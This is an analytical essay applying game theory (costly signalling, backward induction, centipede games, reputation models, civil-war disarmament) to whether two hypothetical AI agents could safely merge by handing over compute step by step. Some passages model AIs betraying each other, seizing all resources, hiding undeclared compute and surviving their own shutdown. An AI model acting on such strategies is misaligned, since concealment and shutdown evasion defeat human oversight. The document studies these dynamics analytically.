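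Kydd replies that peaceful and hostile types lose equally if a rival exploits their concession, but only the hostile type also gives up the chance to exploit the rival right now. So the peaceful type should always be willing to cooperate at somewhat higher stakes than the hostile type, and the stakes of the right first concession fall between the two types' limits. Yoder and Haynes add that a rational state cannot ignore a signal that peaceful states are more likely to send than hostile ones. In their view, this makes offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational states, though it could still describe how real leaders behave. Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay published a model in 2013 that they thought supported the realists, but its players can only exchange messages that don't directly affect their payoffs, so it doesn't address concessions that do.

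The reply shows that suitable stakes exist, given the right payoffs, but not that anyone can find them. In the first of the two versions above, the first handover has to be between 16.7 and 20 units at a trust of 0.1, and between about 23 and 30 at 0.15. A pair that mistakes a trust of 0.1 for 0.15 would therefore choose a first step that no trustworthy agent dares to take. States face a further difficulty, because treaties and troop withdrawals do not come in units and two governments may disagree about how much a concession is worth. A and B can divide compute as finely as they like, so they would have less trouble with the size of the step, but each would still need a good idea of how far the other trusts it.

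Changes in power make it harder for a concession to show that a rival is trustworthy. If B is building new data centres quickly, an untrustworthy B has a reason to cooperate today and betray A later, when B is stronger and would gain more from the betrayal. A first step that would have tempted it to cheat if power were stable may now be too small to do so. Yoder and Haynes accept that this is an obstacle, but they cite four papers from 2019 and 2020, all written by one or both of them, which find that reassurance is still possible in theory.

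Kydd's players also see each other's first move without error, but real rivals often don't. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models costly reassurance across successive generations of players, each of which gets private information that may be wrong. Over a middle range of costs, only private bad news makes ordinary players hesitate over whether to reassure the other side, and hostile players imitate them just enough to keep the other side undecided. Even a small chance that these private exchanges leak can lock later generations into lasting peace or conflict. A and B would be less exposed to this kind of mistake if each could count the units that reach the joint successor.

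### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd thought that Gorbachev had ended the Cold War by doing things that an expansionist Soviet leader would not have done. In his account, the first important costly signal was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, in which the two superpowers agreed to destroy a whole class of land-based missiles. The Soviet army then left Afghanistan. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his forces by half a million men without asking for anything in return. In 1989 he let the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe decide their own internal affairs.

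These Soviet concessions were far larger than the cautious first steps that Osgood recommended in GRIT, and on Kydd's theory that is why they worked. A government that still hoped to dominate Europe would hardly have given up the troops and territory it needed to do so. Western leaders who had dismissed Soviet talk of peace could not dismiss all these concessions as a trick.

One reason to doubt this reading is that American opinion began to shift before the missile treaty. In 1986 Gorbachev released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, which impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics in Washington. The number of exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from about 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. Gorbachev's economic reforms and relaxation of censorship were also under way, and by late 1987 Margaret Thatcher was treating them as a reason to expect progress on arms control.

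Domestic reforms are safer concessions than arms cuts because what the reformer loses depends very little on what the rival does next. If Gorbachev had destroyed missiles and Reagan had cheated, the Soviet Union would have been weaker, but Gorbachev lost very little by releasing Sakharov even if Reagan did nothing in return. In the game, this mostly removes the loss of 1 for cooperating alone. A trustworthy player can then make a concession of any size, even if it is nearly certain that its rival is hostile. But domestic reforms are only indirect signals, since a government can free its dissidents and still have hostile intentions toward its neighbours.

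An AI might be able to do something comparable. B could make large sacrifices to keep its promises to much weaker agents that cannot punish it, and it would lose the same amount however A replied. A would learn something about how B behaves when nobody can retaliate. But the sacrifices would have to be very large, because an untrustworthy B would also make small ones if this helped it get A's 100 units.

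The other doubt concerns Soviet motives. The arms race was a heavy burden on the economy, and a hostile leader who needed a break from it might also have cut his forces, which would make the cuts weaker evidence than they seemed. This explains the troop reductions better than it explains giving up Eastern Europe, which an expansionist would have wanted to keep above all, although subsidies to those allies were also a burden by then. In any case, one episode cannot settle whether the model is right, because the game has so many equilibria that at least one will fit almost any course of events.

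### The game in a laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model by paying people to play it. They ran 18 sessions at Purdue University with 321 subjects, nearly all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. Subjects played 24 to 43 games per session, with a new partner drawn at random for each game.

The computer made each player trustworthy or untrustworthy by assigning payoffs. In the second round, a trustworthy player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for defecting against a cooperator, 33 cents for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. An untrustworthy player earned the same amounts, except that mutual cooperation earned 67 cents and defecting against a cooperator earned $1. These are the payoffs from the first table in different units. Players knew their own type and the probability that their partner was trustworthy, which was 1/3, 1/2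 or 2/3. The first-round stakes were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. After the first round, each player guessed the partner's type, earned 50 cents if the guess was correct, and reported how confident they were in it.

The signals worked as Kydd describes. As the stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4, untrustworthy players became much less likely to cooperate in the first round, while the rate for trustworthy players stayed about the same until the stakes passed 0.6. At stakes of 0.2, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated in the first round were trustworthy. At stakes of 2, nearly 85 per cent were, but few players of either type cooperated. Subjects' trust rose more after a concession made at higher stakes. As a result, pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate.

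Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated in the second round much less often than the theory predicts. The model implies that they should always do so under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all levels of trust combined, the highest rate was just over 40 per cent, at stakes of 0.6. Even when players knew that two thirds of potential partners were trustworthy, the rate never rose above 54 per cent. At the lowest level of trust, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1, a range that includes the values at which Kydd's signals should work perfectly.

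Much of this failure came from trustworthy players who would not take the first step. Yoder and Haynes used the other subjects' actual behaviour to work out when cooperating would have earned such a player more, and found that trustworthy players defected in 43.4 per cent of those cases. With trust at its highest level and stakes of 0.6, first-round cooperation was worth 91 cents on average and defection 65 cents, so defecting cost these players an average of 26 cents.

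Some of the players who defected may have disliked risk, but they also drew worse conclusions from their partner's behaviour. When their partner cooperated, their trust rose by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 for players who had cooperated, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent. Experience did not help, since behaviour hardly changed during a session. Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a trait of some people and not a rational response to danger.

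This kind of pessimism makes cooperation less attractive for everyone else. Suppose that two thirds of rivals are trustworthy but only 57 per cent of those dare to cooperate. The chance of meeting a trustworthy rival that cooperates is then only about 38 per cent. A trustworthy AI that wants to merge would have to allow for this, unless it had good reason to think its rival reasons more calmly than the students did.

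The subjects were students playing for a dollar, and Yoder and Haynes grant that experienced officials might follow the model more closely. But the experiment left out most of what makes reassurance difficult in practice. The subjects knew the exact stakes and the exact payoffs and probability of each type, all of which real rivals would have to estimate. They also had no history with their partners.

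### Why Kydd's last round holds

Cooperation can survive in the second and final round of Kydd's game because a trustworthy player gets 2 by cooperating with a cooperative rival and only 1 by betraying it. The player therefore prefers to cooperate, even though no one could punish a betrayal afterward.

If both types did better by betraying in the last round, every player would be untrustworthy by definition. All of them would defect in the second round whatever happened in the first, so nobody would gain from a concession and nobody would make one. The formula gives the same result, since both ends of the separating range are 0 at t = 0.

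A costly first step can at best reveal whether B would deliver its last units, or shut itself down, once A can no longer respond, but it cannot make B willing to do so. Under the merger's original prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, neither agent would do so, and if both know this, no concession of any size will reassure either of them.

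## How does the last irreversible step undo the steps before it?

In the ten-step merger, later gains outweigh the temptation at the first nine steps only if both sides expect the later steps to go ahead. Backward induction tests that expectation by working back from step 10 to step 1.

### From step 10 back to step 1

Suppose A and B have completed nine steps. The joint successor holds 180 units, which are worth 135 to each side, and each side still has 10 units of its own. Their final totals now depend only on step 10:

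| | B delivers | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A delivers** | 150, 150 | 142.5, 152.5 |
| **A withholds** | 152.5, 142.5 | 145, 145 |

A gets 2.5 more by withholding, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Because no deliveries come after this one, both withhold and each ends with 145.

At step 9, each side has 20 units left. Both know that neither will deliver anything at step 10, however step 9 turns out. If both deliver at step 9, each ends with 145. If A withholds while B delivers, A ends with 147.5 and B with 137.5. If both withhold, each ends with 140. Again, each side ends with 2.5 more if it withholds, whatever the other does. The prospect of gaining 5 by completing step 10 was supposed to keep them honest at step 9, but they will not complete step 10.

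Step 8 then has nothing after it either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to step 1. At step 1, A expects 2.5 more from withholding than from delivering, whatever B does: 107.5 rather than 105 if B delivers, and 100 rather than 97.5 if B withholds. So neither side hands over even its first 10 units, and each keeps 100 when it could have had 150. This collapse from the last step back to the first is called *unravelling*.

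At step 10, the last step, A can't prevent a betrayal by threatening to deliver nothing more afterward. The threat is credible, but A will deliver nothing more in any case, so B loses nothing if A carries it out. Leaving out step 10 doesn't help, because step 9 then becomes the last step and has the same problem.

The result also holds under Nash equilibrium, a weaker test than subgame perfection. If a pair of plans includes any deliveries, there is a last step at which one occurs. A side that delivers at that step could keep its 10 units instead and gain 2.5, and it would lose nothing afterwards because no more deliveries were coming. The plans are therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

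### What the argument assumes

The induction uses four assumptions:

1. Both sides know from the start which step is the last.
2. Every step is a prisoner's dilemma, including the last one. If each side preferred to deliver at step 10 as long as the other did, the induction would have nowhere to start.
3. The payoffs and both sides' rationality are *common knowledge*. Each side knows the payoffs and knows that the other will choose whatever brings it most, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.
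4. Nobody outside the deal enforces it.

The third assumption is a strong one. At step 10, A only has to know its own payoffs. At step 9, A has to know that B will be rational at step 10. At step 8, A has to know that B knows that A will be rational, since otherwise B might deliver at step 9 in the hope of earning a delivery at step 10. Each earlier step adds a link to this chain of knowledge, so A's decision at step 1 depends on nine links.

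If the merger is cut into a thousand steps of 0.1 units each, the temptation at each step falls to 0.025, and completing a step gains each side 0.05. But both sides can still see the last step coming, that step is still a prisoner's dilemma, and there is still no court. The chain of knowledge is now 999 links long, but if the knowledge really is common, it covers a chain of any length.

Backward induction depends only on which payoff is larger, not on how much larger it is. Two agents who reason this way will each forgo a gain of 50 because neither will accept a loss of 0.025 at the end. On this view, gradual transfer doesn't solve the problem, because any method A and B could use to make every small handover safe could also have made one large handover safe.

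People also disagree about what it means for rationality to be common knowledge. Suppose B has delivered eight times. The argument implies that a rational B would never have delivered, so critics ask why A should still expect B to behave rationally at step 9. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) defends the induction by interpreting the assumption to mean that, even after such a surprise, the players would still be rational and would still know this about each other. This saves the argument, but few real agents could meet that condition, and the article itself holds that the implications for ordinary, imperfect players are limited.

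### The chain store and the centipede

The ten-step merger is a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, since A and B face the same dilemma ten times. Such games are nearly as old as the prisoner's dilemma itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a hundred rounds in a row in early 1950.

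In the late 1970s, two games cast doubt on whether following backward induction is always sensible (Kamiński 2017). One came from the economist Reinhard Selten, who had introduced subgame perfection in 1965. In Selten (1978), *The chain store paradox*, a chain has a branch in each of 20 towns, and in each town one local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The rivals decide one after another, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns.

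*Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) introduced the other game and also set out the payoffs in Selten's chain-store game. If a rival stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters and the chain tolerates it, each gets 2. If it enters and the chain starts a price war, each gets 0.

In the twentieth town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it tolerates an entrant and earns 2. The twentieth rival foresees this and enters. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, so the chain tolerates that entrant too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 rivals enter, and the chain earns 40 in total.

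Most people intuitively think the chain should fight the first few entrants to scare off the rest. Even if it earned nothing from 11 price wars, it would still come out ahead, with 45, if the other nine rivals then stayed away. In his 1974 working paper of the same title, Selten calls the conflict between plausible behaviour and game-theoretical reasoning disturbing, and connects it with the known difficulties of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

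The chain wants a reputation for toughness, and A and B each want one for keeping their word. Under the four assumptions, neither reputation can form. Everyone can already work out from the payoffs how a player will act at the end, so its conduct in earlier rounds cannot change their minds.

Rosenthal's game later became known as the *centipede game*. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) give a six-turn version in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. Two players, A and B, take turns choosing to take or pass. Taking ends the game and gives the taker 75 per cent of a shared pot and the other player the rest. Passing increases the pot by 40 and gives the other player the next decision. If B passes at turn 6, both get nothing.

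| Turn | Who decides | Pot | Taker gets | Other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | A | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | B | 160 | 120 | 40 |
| 5 | A | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | B | 240 | 180 | 60 |

At turn 6, B takes 180 because passing would bring it nothing. A therefore expects only 60 if it passes at turn 5, so it takes 150. B expects 50 if it passes at turn 4, so it takes 120. For the same reason, A takes 90 at turn 3 rather than pass and get 40, and B takes 60 at turn 2 rather than pass and get 30. At turn 1, A would get only 20 by passing, so it takes 30 and leaves B with 10. Saponara and colleagues also describe a version in which a final pass splits the pot equally. The solution is the same, because B still prefers 75 per cent of the pot to half.

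A would have done better to be betrayed later in the game. If both players pass until turn 4 and B then takes, A gets 40, and if they pass until turn 6, A gets 60. In the merger, too, a side betrayed at step 9 ends with 137.5, more than the 100 each side gets when both follow the induction.

The merger becomes a centipede game if A and B take turns delivering instead of delivering at once. Each delivery of 10 units lowers the giver's payoff by 2.5 and raises the other side's by 7.5. B makes the twentieth and last delivery, and would end with 152.5 if it kept its units and 150 if it handed them over, so it keeps them. A expects this and withholds the delivery before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so A never makes the first delivery.

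Rosenthal thought players should treat a rival's later moves as uncertain, and that even modest uncertainty near the end could make it sensible to pass near the beginning. He did not present the game as advice to stop at once.

### A last step that cannot be made small

So far the last step has been no larger than the others, so a defender of gradual merging can say that the problem, though awkward in theory, concerns only 2.5 units of value out of 150, or 0.025 with a thousand steps. The stronger form of the objection is that the last step cannot be made that small.

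Besides compute, A and B must each hand over their means of stopping the other, such as weapons, or access codes that could shut down the other's machines. If both keep these, they have not really merged, because two agents remain that could go to war. Suppose they give them up at the last step, and that if only one side does so, the other can seize everything, including what the successor holds. The side that seizes everything then has all 200 units to use for its own goals, and the victim has nothing.

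| | B gives up its means | B keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives up its means** | 150, 150 | 0, 200 |
| **A keeps them** | 200, 0 | 120, 120 |

The figure of 120 assumes that if both sides keep their means, the successor still works for both, but each side loses 30 guarding against the other. Any figure between 0 and 150 would still make this a prisoner's dilemma.

B gains 50 by cheating at the last step, because it gets 200 instead of 150, and this gain is the same whether nine steps or 999 came before. In the original single handover, cheating gained only 25 and left the victim with 75. Here, A can watch B make 999 honest deliveries and then lose everything at the next one.

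Some means of stopping a rival can't be divided. An access code, for example, either works or doesn't. Others can be handed over in units, but the protection they give may not fall gradually. If A needs at least three missiles to deter an attack, it loses little protection by going from ten to three and almost all of it by going from three to two. Smaller steps would add more harmless handovers before the dangerous one without making the dangerous one any safer.

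A last step this large also requires much more trustworthy agents. In the earlier stag hunt, an agent that lost 35 by betraying its partner preferred to deliver. The same agent would betray here, because 200 less 35 is 165, still more than 150. Its dislike of betrayal would have to be worth more than 50 to stop it. If it were worth 60, the agent would do better to give up its means only if it thought its rival was more than about 92 per cent likely to do so too, compared with 71 per cent in the single handover.

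The two sides could stop just before the last step and accept the standoff. Each would then have 120, up from 100 at the start. The final delivery of compute would become the last step, with a temptation of only 2.5. Under the four assumptions, even that is enough to unravel the sequence. If a pair could somehow get past this small last step, they would still give up 30 each to avoid the large one.

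Another response is that a successor with 200 units of compute might protect a side that has disarmed, so the other side would gain little by keeping its weapons. But a successor strong enough to overrule both originals already has the power that the last step was supposed to give it. The dangerous step would then be the earlier one that gave it this power, and the question would be whether either side could profit by cheating there. The expectation in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs will merge easily depends on AIs finding a way past the dangerous step, wherever it falls.

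### Disarmament after civil wars

Human enemies face a similar step when they try to end a civil war. The political scientist Barbara Walter noted in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 20 per cent of civil wars. States that make peace keep their own armies and can defend themselves if the peace fails. The two sides in a civil war have to combine into one state with one army, so the settlement removes each side's means of enforcing it.

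Walter thought that disarming gradually and reciprocally would not solve the problem, because even the most gradual plan reaches a point where a side can no longer defend itself, and its enemy need only wait for that moment. She added that a plan that is 95 per cent safe may still be unacceptable when the other 5 per cent means annihilation. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the rebel movements in Rhodesia, said during the war that he would rather control the army and let his opponent Ian Smith have every seat in parliament than the other way round.

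Her evidence comes from 41 civil wars. In six of them an outside power guaranteed both sides' safety, and all six ended in settlements that lasted at least five years. Only two of the other 35 did. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the sides held serious talks in only 11 of those 35 wars. Among wars with serious talks, the success rate was six of six with a guarantee and two of 11 without one. The two exceptions, Colombia and Yemen, fit her explanation because their wars were fought largely by armed peasants and hired tribal forces, so the rivals had no organised armies of their own to disband.

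Six guarantees are few, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee settlements that are likely to succeed anyway. Walter tried to rule this out by looking separately at the wars with negotiations and by showing that the parties themselves often insisted on a guarantee. A more serious problem is that she counted a massive foreign force as a guarantee if it brought peace, which partly builds success into the definition. Chad's factions were promised African peacekeepers in 1979, but the force did not arrive on schedule, and she counted Chad among the wars without a guarantee.

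It is also unclear how forceful a guarantee has to be, a question that *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* examines. By Walter's own account, Nicaragua's 1989 settlement held with only 260 unarmed United Nations peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers, although it also gave the rebels zones they could police themselves.

These wars are better evidence for the danger of a large last step than for complete unravelling. In 16 of the 17 wars with negotiations, the two sides drafted at least a ceasefire. They would have had no reason to begin if each had reasoned backward from disarmament and known that the other did the same. Signing a ceasefire risks little, but some rivals went further. Chad's factions formed a joint government in November 1979, but it collapsed by the following March, before they had dissolved their armies as agreed.

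## Does the unravelling survive doubt about the rival?

Backward induction requires A and B each to be certain that the other is rational, is selfish, and has the same last step in mind. Real rivals may doubt any of these things, and even slight doubt can lead selfish players to cooperate for most of a long game.

### Doubt about rationality

The game theorist Robert Aumann gave the induction its most precise defence in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), which proves that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, a game of perfect information reaches the backward-induction outcome. In such a game the players move one at a time and see every earlier move, so the theorem applies to the merger in which A and B take turns delivering. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) states the theorem for games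 without relevant ties, which roughly means that a player choosing a move is never indifferent between two outcomes that are still possible. The turn-taking merger meets that condition too.

The theorem uses a demanding idea of rationality, in which each player would act rationally at every point where it could have to move, even at points it knows the game will never reach. A withholds the first delivery because of what B would do at the twentieth, even though withholding the first means B never has to make that decision.

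If A delivers anyway, B has seen a move that the theory rules out. According to *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (Broome and Rabinowicz, 1999), B might then doubt that A is rational, that A believes B is rational, or that A believes B believes A is rational. Any of these doubts could give B a reason to deliver too, in the hope that A will deliver again. But if a surprising first delivery can lead B to deliver, A may have had a good reason to make it, which casts doubt on the argument that a rational A would never do so.

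Objections of this kind date from the late 1980s. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*, names Philip Reny, Ken Binmore, Cristina Bicchieri, Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden among those who found the assumptions behind the induction implausible or even incoherent. Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, attacked the induction in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They argued that two players who start out rational are not entitled to assume that they will keep believing in each other's rationality no matter what happens in earlier rounds.

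Aumann's theorem doesn't specify how B would revise its beliefs. Samet (1997) explains in *Counterfactuals in Wonderland* that in Aumann's model, common knowledge of rationality would survive any deviation, so after each surprise the players would resume following the induction from wherever they were. Samet compares this to Humpty Dumpty's confidence that the King's men would put him together again if he fell. General principles of rational belief don't settle the matter either. Bonanno points out in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that they require a player's beliefs to be coherent but usually leave open what the player should believe under a given supposition.

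Aumann thought the objection unsound, and his *On the Centipede Game* (1998) also gives a new proof that avoids it for games like this one. The proof assumes only that both players will choose rationally at the points they actually reach, and that this is common knowledge at the start. Suppose that, given this knowledge, the latest delivery that could take place is the seventh, which is A's. A knows that no delivery can follow it. A would lose 2.5 by making it and gain nothing in return, so a rational A would not make it. The seventh delivery therefore cannot take place, and the same argument rules out any other delivery as the latest possible one. The proof does not depend on what B would think after a surprising move.

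Aumann's proof does not cover what B should do after A delivers, because a delivery means that the common knowledge the proof assumes did not exist. In *Rationality and backward induction* (1997), Binmore argues that the right way to interpret a deviation depends on the context, which the formal models leave out. He later allowed, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

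The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction, which appears to contradict Aumann's theorem. Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, shows that both results hold, because Aumann and Stalnaker mean different things by what a player would do if it reached a certain point. The remaining disagreement is about which meaning suits real players, not about the mathematics.

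*A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) finds that the induction requires each player to know that the players will be rational at later decisions, whether or not they were rational at earlier ones. In a merger, a surprising delivery by A therefore undermines the induction only if it makes B expect further surprises. B should keep A's 10 units and stop if it thinks A made a single mistake, but should deliver as well if it thinks A will keep delivering as long as B does.

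### A small chance that the rival reciprocates

If A is selfish, it would like B to believe that A is an agent of that kind. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed how much a selfish player can gain from such a belief, even a weak one.

In Kreps and colleagues' main model, player A is certainly selfish. Player B is probably selfish too, but there is a small probability q that it can only play tit-for-tat. Mutual defection gives each player 0, and mutual cooperation gives each player 1. A player that defects alone gets a, which is more than 1, and a player that cooperates alone gets b, which is less than 0. Kreps and colleagues also assume that a + b is less than 2, so that the players can't do better by taking turns to exploit each other.

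If a selfish B defects when tit-for-tat would have cooperated, it reveals that it is selfish. From then on, both sides know that they are both selfish, and cooperation unravels at once. B can therefore profit from such a defection only once, and by no more than a.

Suppose instead that B goes on imitating tit-for-tat with n rounds left. A can secure an expected payoff of at least qn + b by cooperating until B defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. If B really plays tit-for-tat, A gets the full n, and if B is selfish, A is exploited at most once. An imitator of tit-for-tat never falls more than a − b behind its partner, so B can also expect a payoff that grows with n. When enough rounds remain, that payoff is worth more than a single betrayal, so B keeps imitating tit-for-tat.

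From this, Kreps and colleagues derive a limit on defection. In every equilibrium of their model, the number of rounds in which either player defects has a ceiling that depends on q, a and b but not on the length of the game. They also consider only those equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other. In these, nobody defects as long as the number of rounds left is greater than

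3 + (2a − 4b)/q

In the merger, each side gains 5 from a completed step, a side that withholds alone gains 7.5, and a side that delivers alone loses 2.5. Dividing by 5 gives a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, so the limit is 3 + 5/q, or 103 steps when q is 5 per cent. In a merger of a thousand small steps, at least the first 897 would therefore go through. A merger of ten steps is shorter than the limit, so the formula doesn't guarantee that any of them would go through.

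But the limit is loose. Kreps and colleagues give a case where it allows defection in the last ten rounds, although defection should occur only in the last one. The ten-step merger is short enough to solve directly.

### The ten-step merger with a doubtful partner

Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is a reciprocator, an agent that delivers at every step as long as A has always delivered before. Otherwise B is selfish. A is selfish, and B knows it.

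At step 10, A and a selfish B both withhold. A selfish B also withholds at step 9, because it has nothing to gain from A at step 10. If A delivers at step 9, it gains 5 from a reciprocator and then another 7.5 by betraying it at step 10, but it loses 2.5 if B is selfish. If A withholds at step 9, it gains 7.5 from a reciprocator and nothing from a selfish B. Delivering is at least as good when

12.5q − 2.5(1 − q) ≥ 7.5q

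which holds when q is at least 1/3. At 40 per cent, A therefore delivers.

At step 8, a selfish B gains 7.5 if it withholds, but the merger then stops. If it delivers, it gains 5 at that step and another 7.5 by betraying A at step 9, for a total of 12.5. So it delivers at step 8, and at every earlier step for the same reason. A delivers too, because each completed step brings it closer to the end, where it may gain if B is a reciprocator.

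If B is selfish, the agents complete eight steps and B betrays A at step 9. Both agents are selfish in this case, but B ends with 147.5 and A with 137.5, more than the 100 each would have had under the unravelling. If B is a reciprocator, they complete nine steps and A betrays B at step 10, so A ends with 152.5 and B with 142.5.

When A thinks a reciprocator is less likely, the danger begins earlier. If A puts the chance at 5 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which both sides always deliver through step 4, but a selfish B delivers only about 42 per cent of the time at step 5. A delivery at that step raises A's estimate that B is a reciprocator from 5 to about 11 per cent, which is enough to keep A in the merger for now. At a later step a selfish B again delivers only some of the time, and a delivery there raises the estimate to 1/3.

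| Chance that B is a reciprocator | Steps at risk of defection | Units each side still holds when the risk begins, in ten steps | The same, in a thousand steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Last 2 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 20% | Last 4 | 40 | 0.4 |
| 5% | Last 6 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 2% | Last 8 | 80 | 0.8 |

The number of dangerous steps does not depend on the length of the merger, because the ratio of gain to temptation is the same at every step. Adding steps therefore reduces the share of compute exposed to cheating, although it did not prevent the unravelling under full certainty. With a thousand steps and a 2 per cent chance that the rival is a reciprocator, the two sides hand over more than 99 per cent of their compute before either has a reason to cheat.

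Whether the unravelling survives depends on what A suspects about its rival. A reciprocator delivers even at step 10, where a selfish A is certain to betray it. Kydd's trustworthy agents would withhold at step 10 from a partner they knew to be selfish. Kreps and colleagues found that if it is common knowledge that one side is selfish, uncertainty about the other side's payoffs is not enough to start any cooperation. If each side thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, they can cooperate in equilibrium until the last few rounds. There is also an equilibrium in which they never start, because each cooperates only if it expects the other to.

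There is some evidence that human players behave as the tit-for-tat model predicts. Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor.

### Doubt about the last step

Even slight uncertainty about when the game ends may also lead selfish players to cooperate. *Cooperation in repeated games* (Neyman, 1999) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which the players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin, and almost always know it exactly. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the margin is a single round.

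Both players may even know the game's length, know that the other knows it, and so on, through a number of layers that grows with the length of the game. If the number of layers is 1 per cent of the number of rounds, a game of a thousand rounds has about ten. The players lack only common knowledge, in which the layers never end. Neyman proved that this gap is enough to allow an equilibrium arbitrarily close to full cooperation.

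But the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. It covers every outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone, including defection in every round. Two rivals could therefore be in the situation Neyman describes and still hand over nothing. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, also notes that this approach allows small inconsistencies between the players' beliefs, which two careful reasoners might not have.

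Salmi proposes a simpler source of doubt. Each player privately knows the date by which it must leave, and the game ends when the first player leaves. In her example, a worker who has accepted another job may not know that a colleague is also leaving. A player with two rounds left thinks its partner may be planning to stay longer and would then cooperate in the next round if treated well now. So the player cooperates in its second-to-last round and defects only in its last.

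In each round of Salmi's game, a player who cooperates loses P and the other player gains R. For a delivery of 10 units in the merger, P is 2.5 and R is 7.5. If the two dates are independent, cooperation can last until one player's final round, as long as the chance of the game continuing after each round is at least P/R, which is 1/3 here.

The dates may also be linked. Let α be the probability that both players have the same date, with the dates otherwise independent. The simple strategy of cooperating until one's own last round, and stopping if the other player defects, can then work only if α is below

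(R − P)/(R + P)

which is 1/2 with the merger's figures. Above that, a player with two rounds left thinks it too likely that its partner is also about to defect. Salmi shows that cooperation can still survive in long games, for any α below 1, if the players start to defect at random as their dates approach. If the dates were public, it would collapse completely.

A and B have little reason for doubts like these. Their schedule is fixed, so anyone who can count the units delivered can work out how many steps are left, and each side can see that the other can do the same. The good records that protect A and B from being cheated at each step also let them see which step is the last.

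Hidden reserves would bring the doubt back. If B might own undeclared compute, A cannot be sure that B will have nothing to offer after step 10. Each side then privately knows when its own supply will run out, much as in Salmi's model. But the same reserves would let an original survive its own shutdown. An audit that finds all the reserves removes both this danger and the uncertainty about the end.

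The case is better for assets that are hard to count. B may know things about chip design or A's weaknesses that it can pass on a little at a time, and A may have no way to tell how much B has left to teach. Neither side could then identify the last useful delivery in advance. A merger could schedule these assets last, although neither side could ever be sure it had received everything.

### What a late betrayal costs

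Doubt about the rival's type or the end date delays the betrayal towards the end of the sequence but does not prevent it. When the last steps are small, the outcome is nearly as good as a completed merger. In the ten-step example, the victim of a betrayal at step 9 still gains 37.5 units of value overall. With a thousand steps, the victim would lose hardly anything.

The same doubt can make things worse when the last step cannot be divided, as with weapons or access codes. A selfish B gives up 2.5 by delivering its final 10 units of compute as promised. If A then disarms and B does not, B ends with 200 instead of the 120 it would have if both stayed armed. A chance of just over 3 per cent that A will disarm is therefore enough to make the delivery worthwhile for B.

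So a selfish B will behave well as long as there is compute to deliver. If A began with a 60 per cent chance that B was trustworthy, and every selfish B would have made the same deliveries, the chance is still 60 per cent after 999 of them. Even an agent with a strong dislike of betrayal needed about 92 per cent before it would disarm. If A mistakes the record of deliveries for evidence that B is trustworthy, it may end up taking a risk it would have refused at the start.

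### Rivals that can inspect each other

People usually have to guess at each other's motives. Two AIs might be able to examine each other's code, training or internal states, which could remove the doubts that support cooperation. How much of that doubt would disappear depends on how they inspect each other.

Suppose B is selfish and A secretly finds this out. Kreps and colleagues analysed a case like this and found that cooperation survives. B is not sure that A knows, so B keeps imitating a reciprocator in the hope that A is deceived. A pretends to be deceived because it also profits while the pretence lasts. If B learns that A knows, but A is not sure that B has learned this, both still go on pretending. Further layers of secret knowledge make no difference. Cooperation ends early only when B's selfishness becomes common knowledge.

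An open inspection is the quickest way to make the agents' selfishness common knowledge. If A and B are both selfish and examine each other at the same time, and each sees what the other finds, neither can pretend to be cooperative. They withhold at step 1 and keep 100 each, whereas under doubt, at the 40 per cent chance in the example, each would have received at least 137.5. Salmi draws a similar lesson for employers, who may preserve teamwork before a reorganisation by telling employees privately instead of announcing it to everyone.

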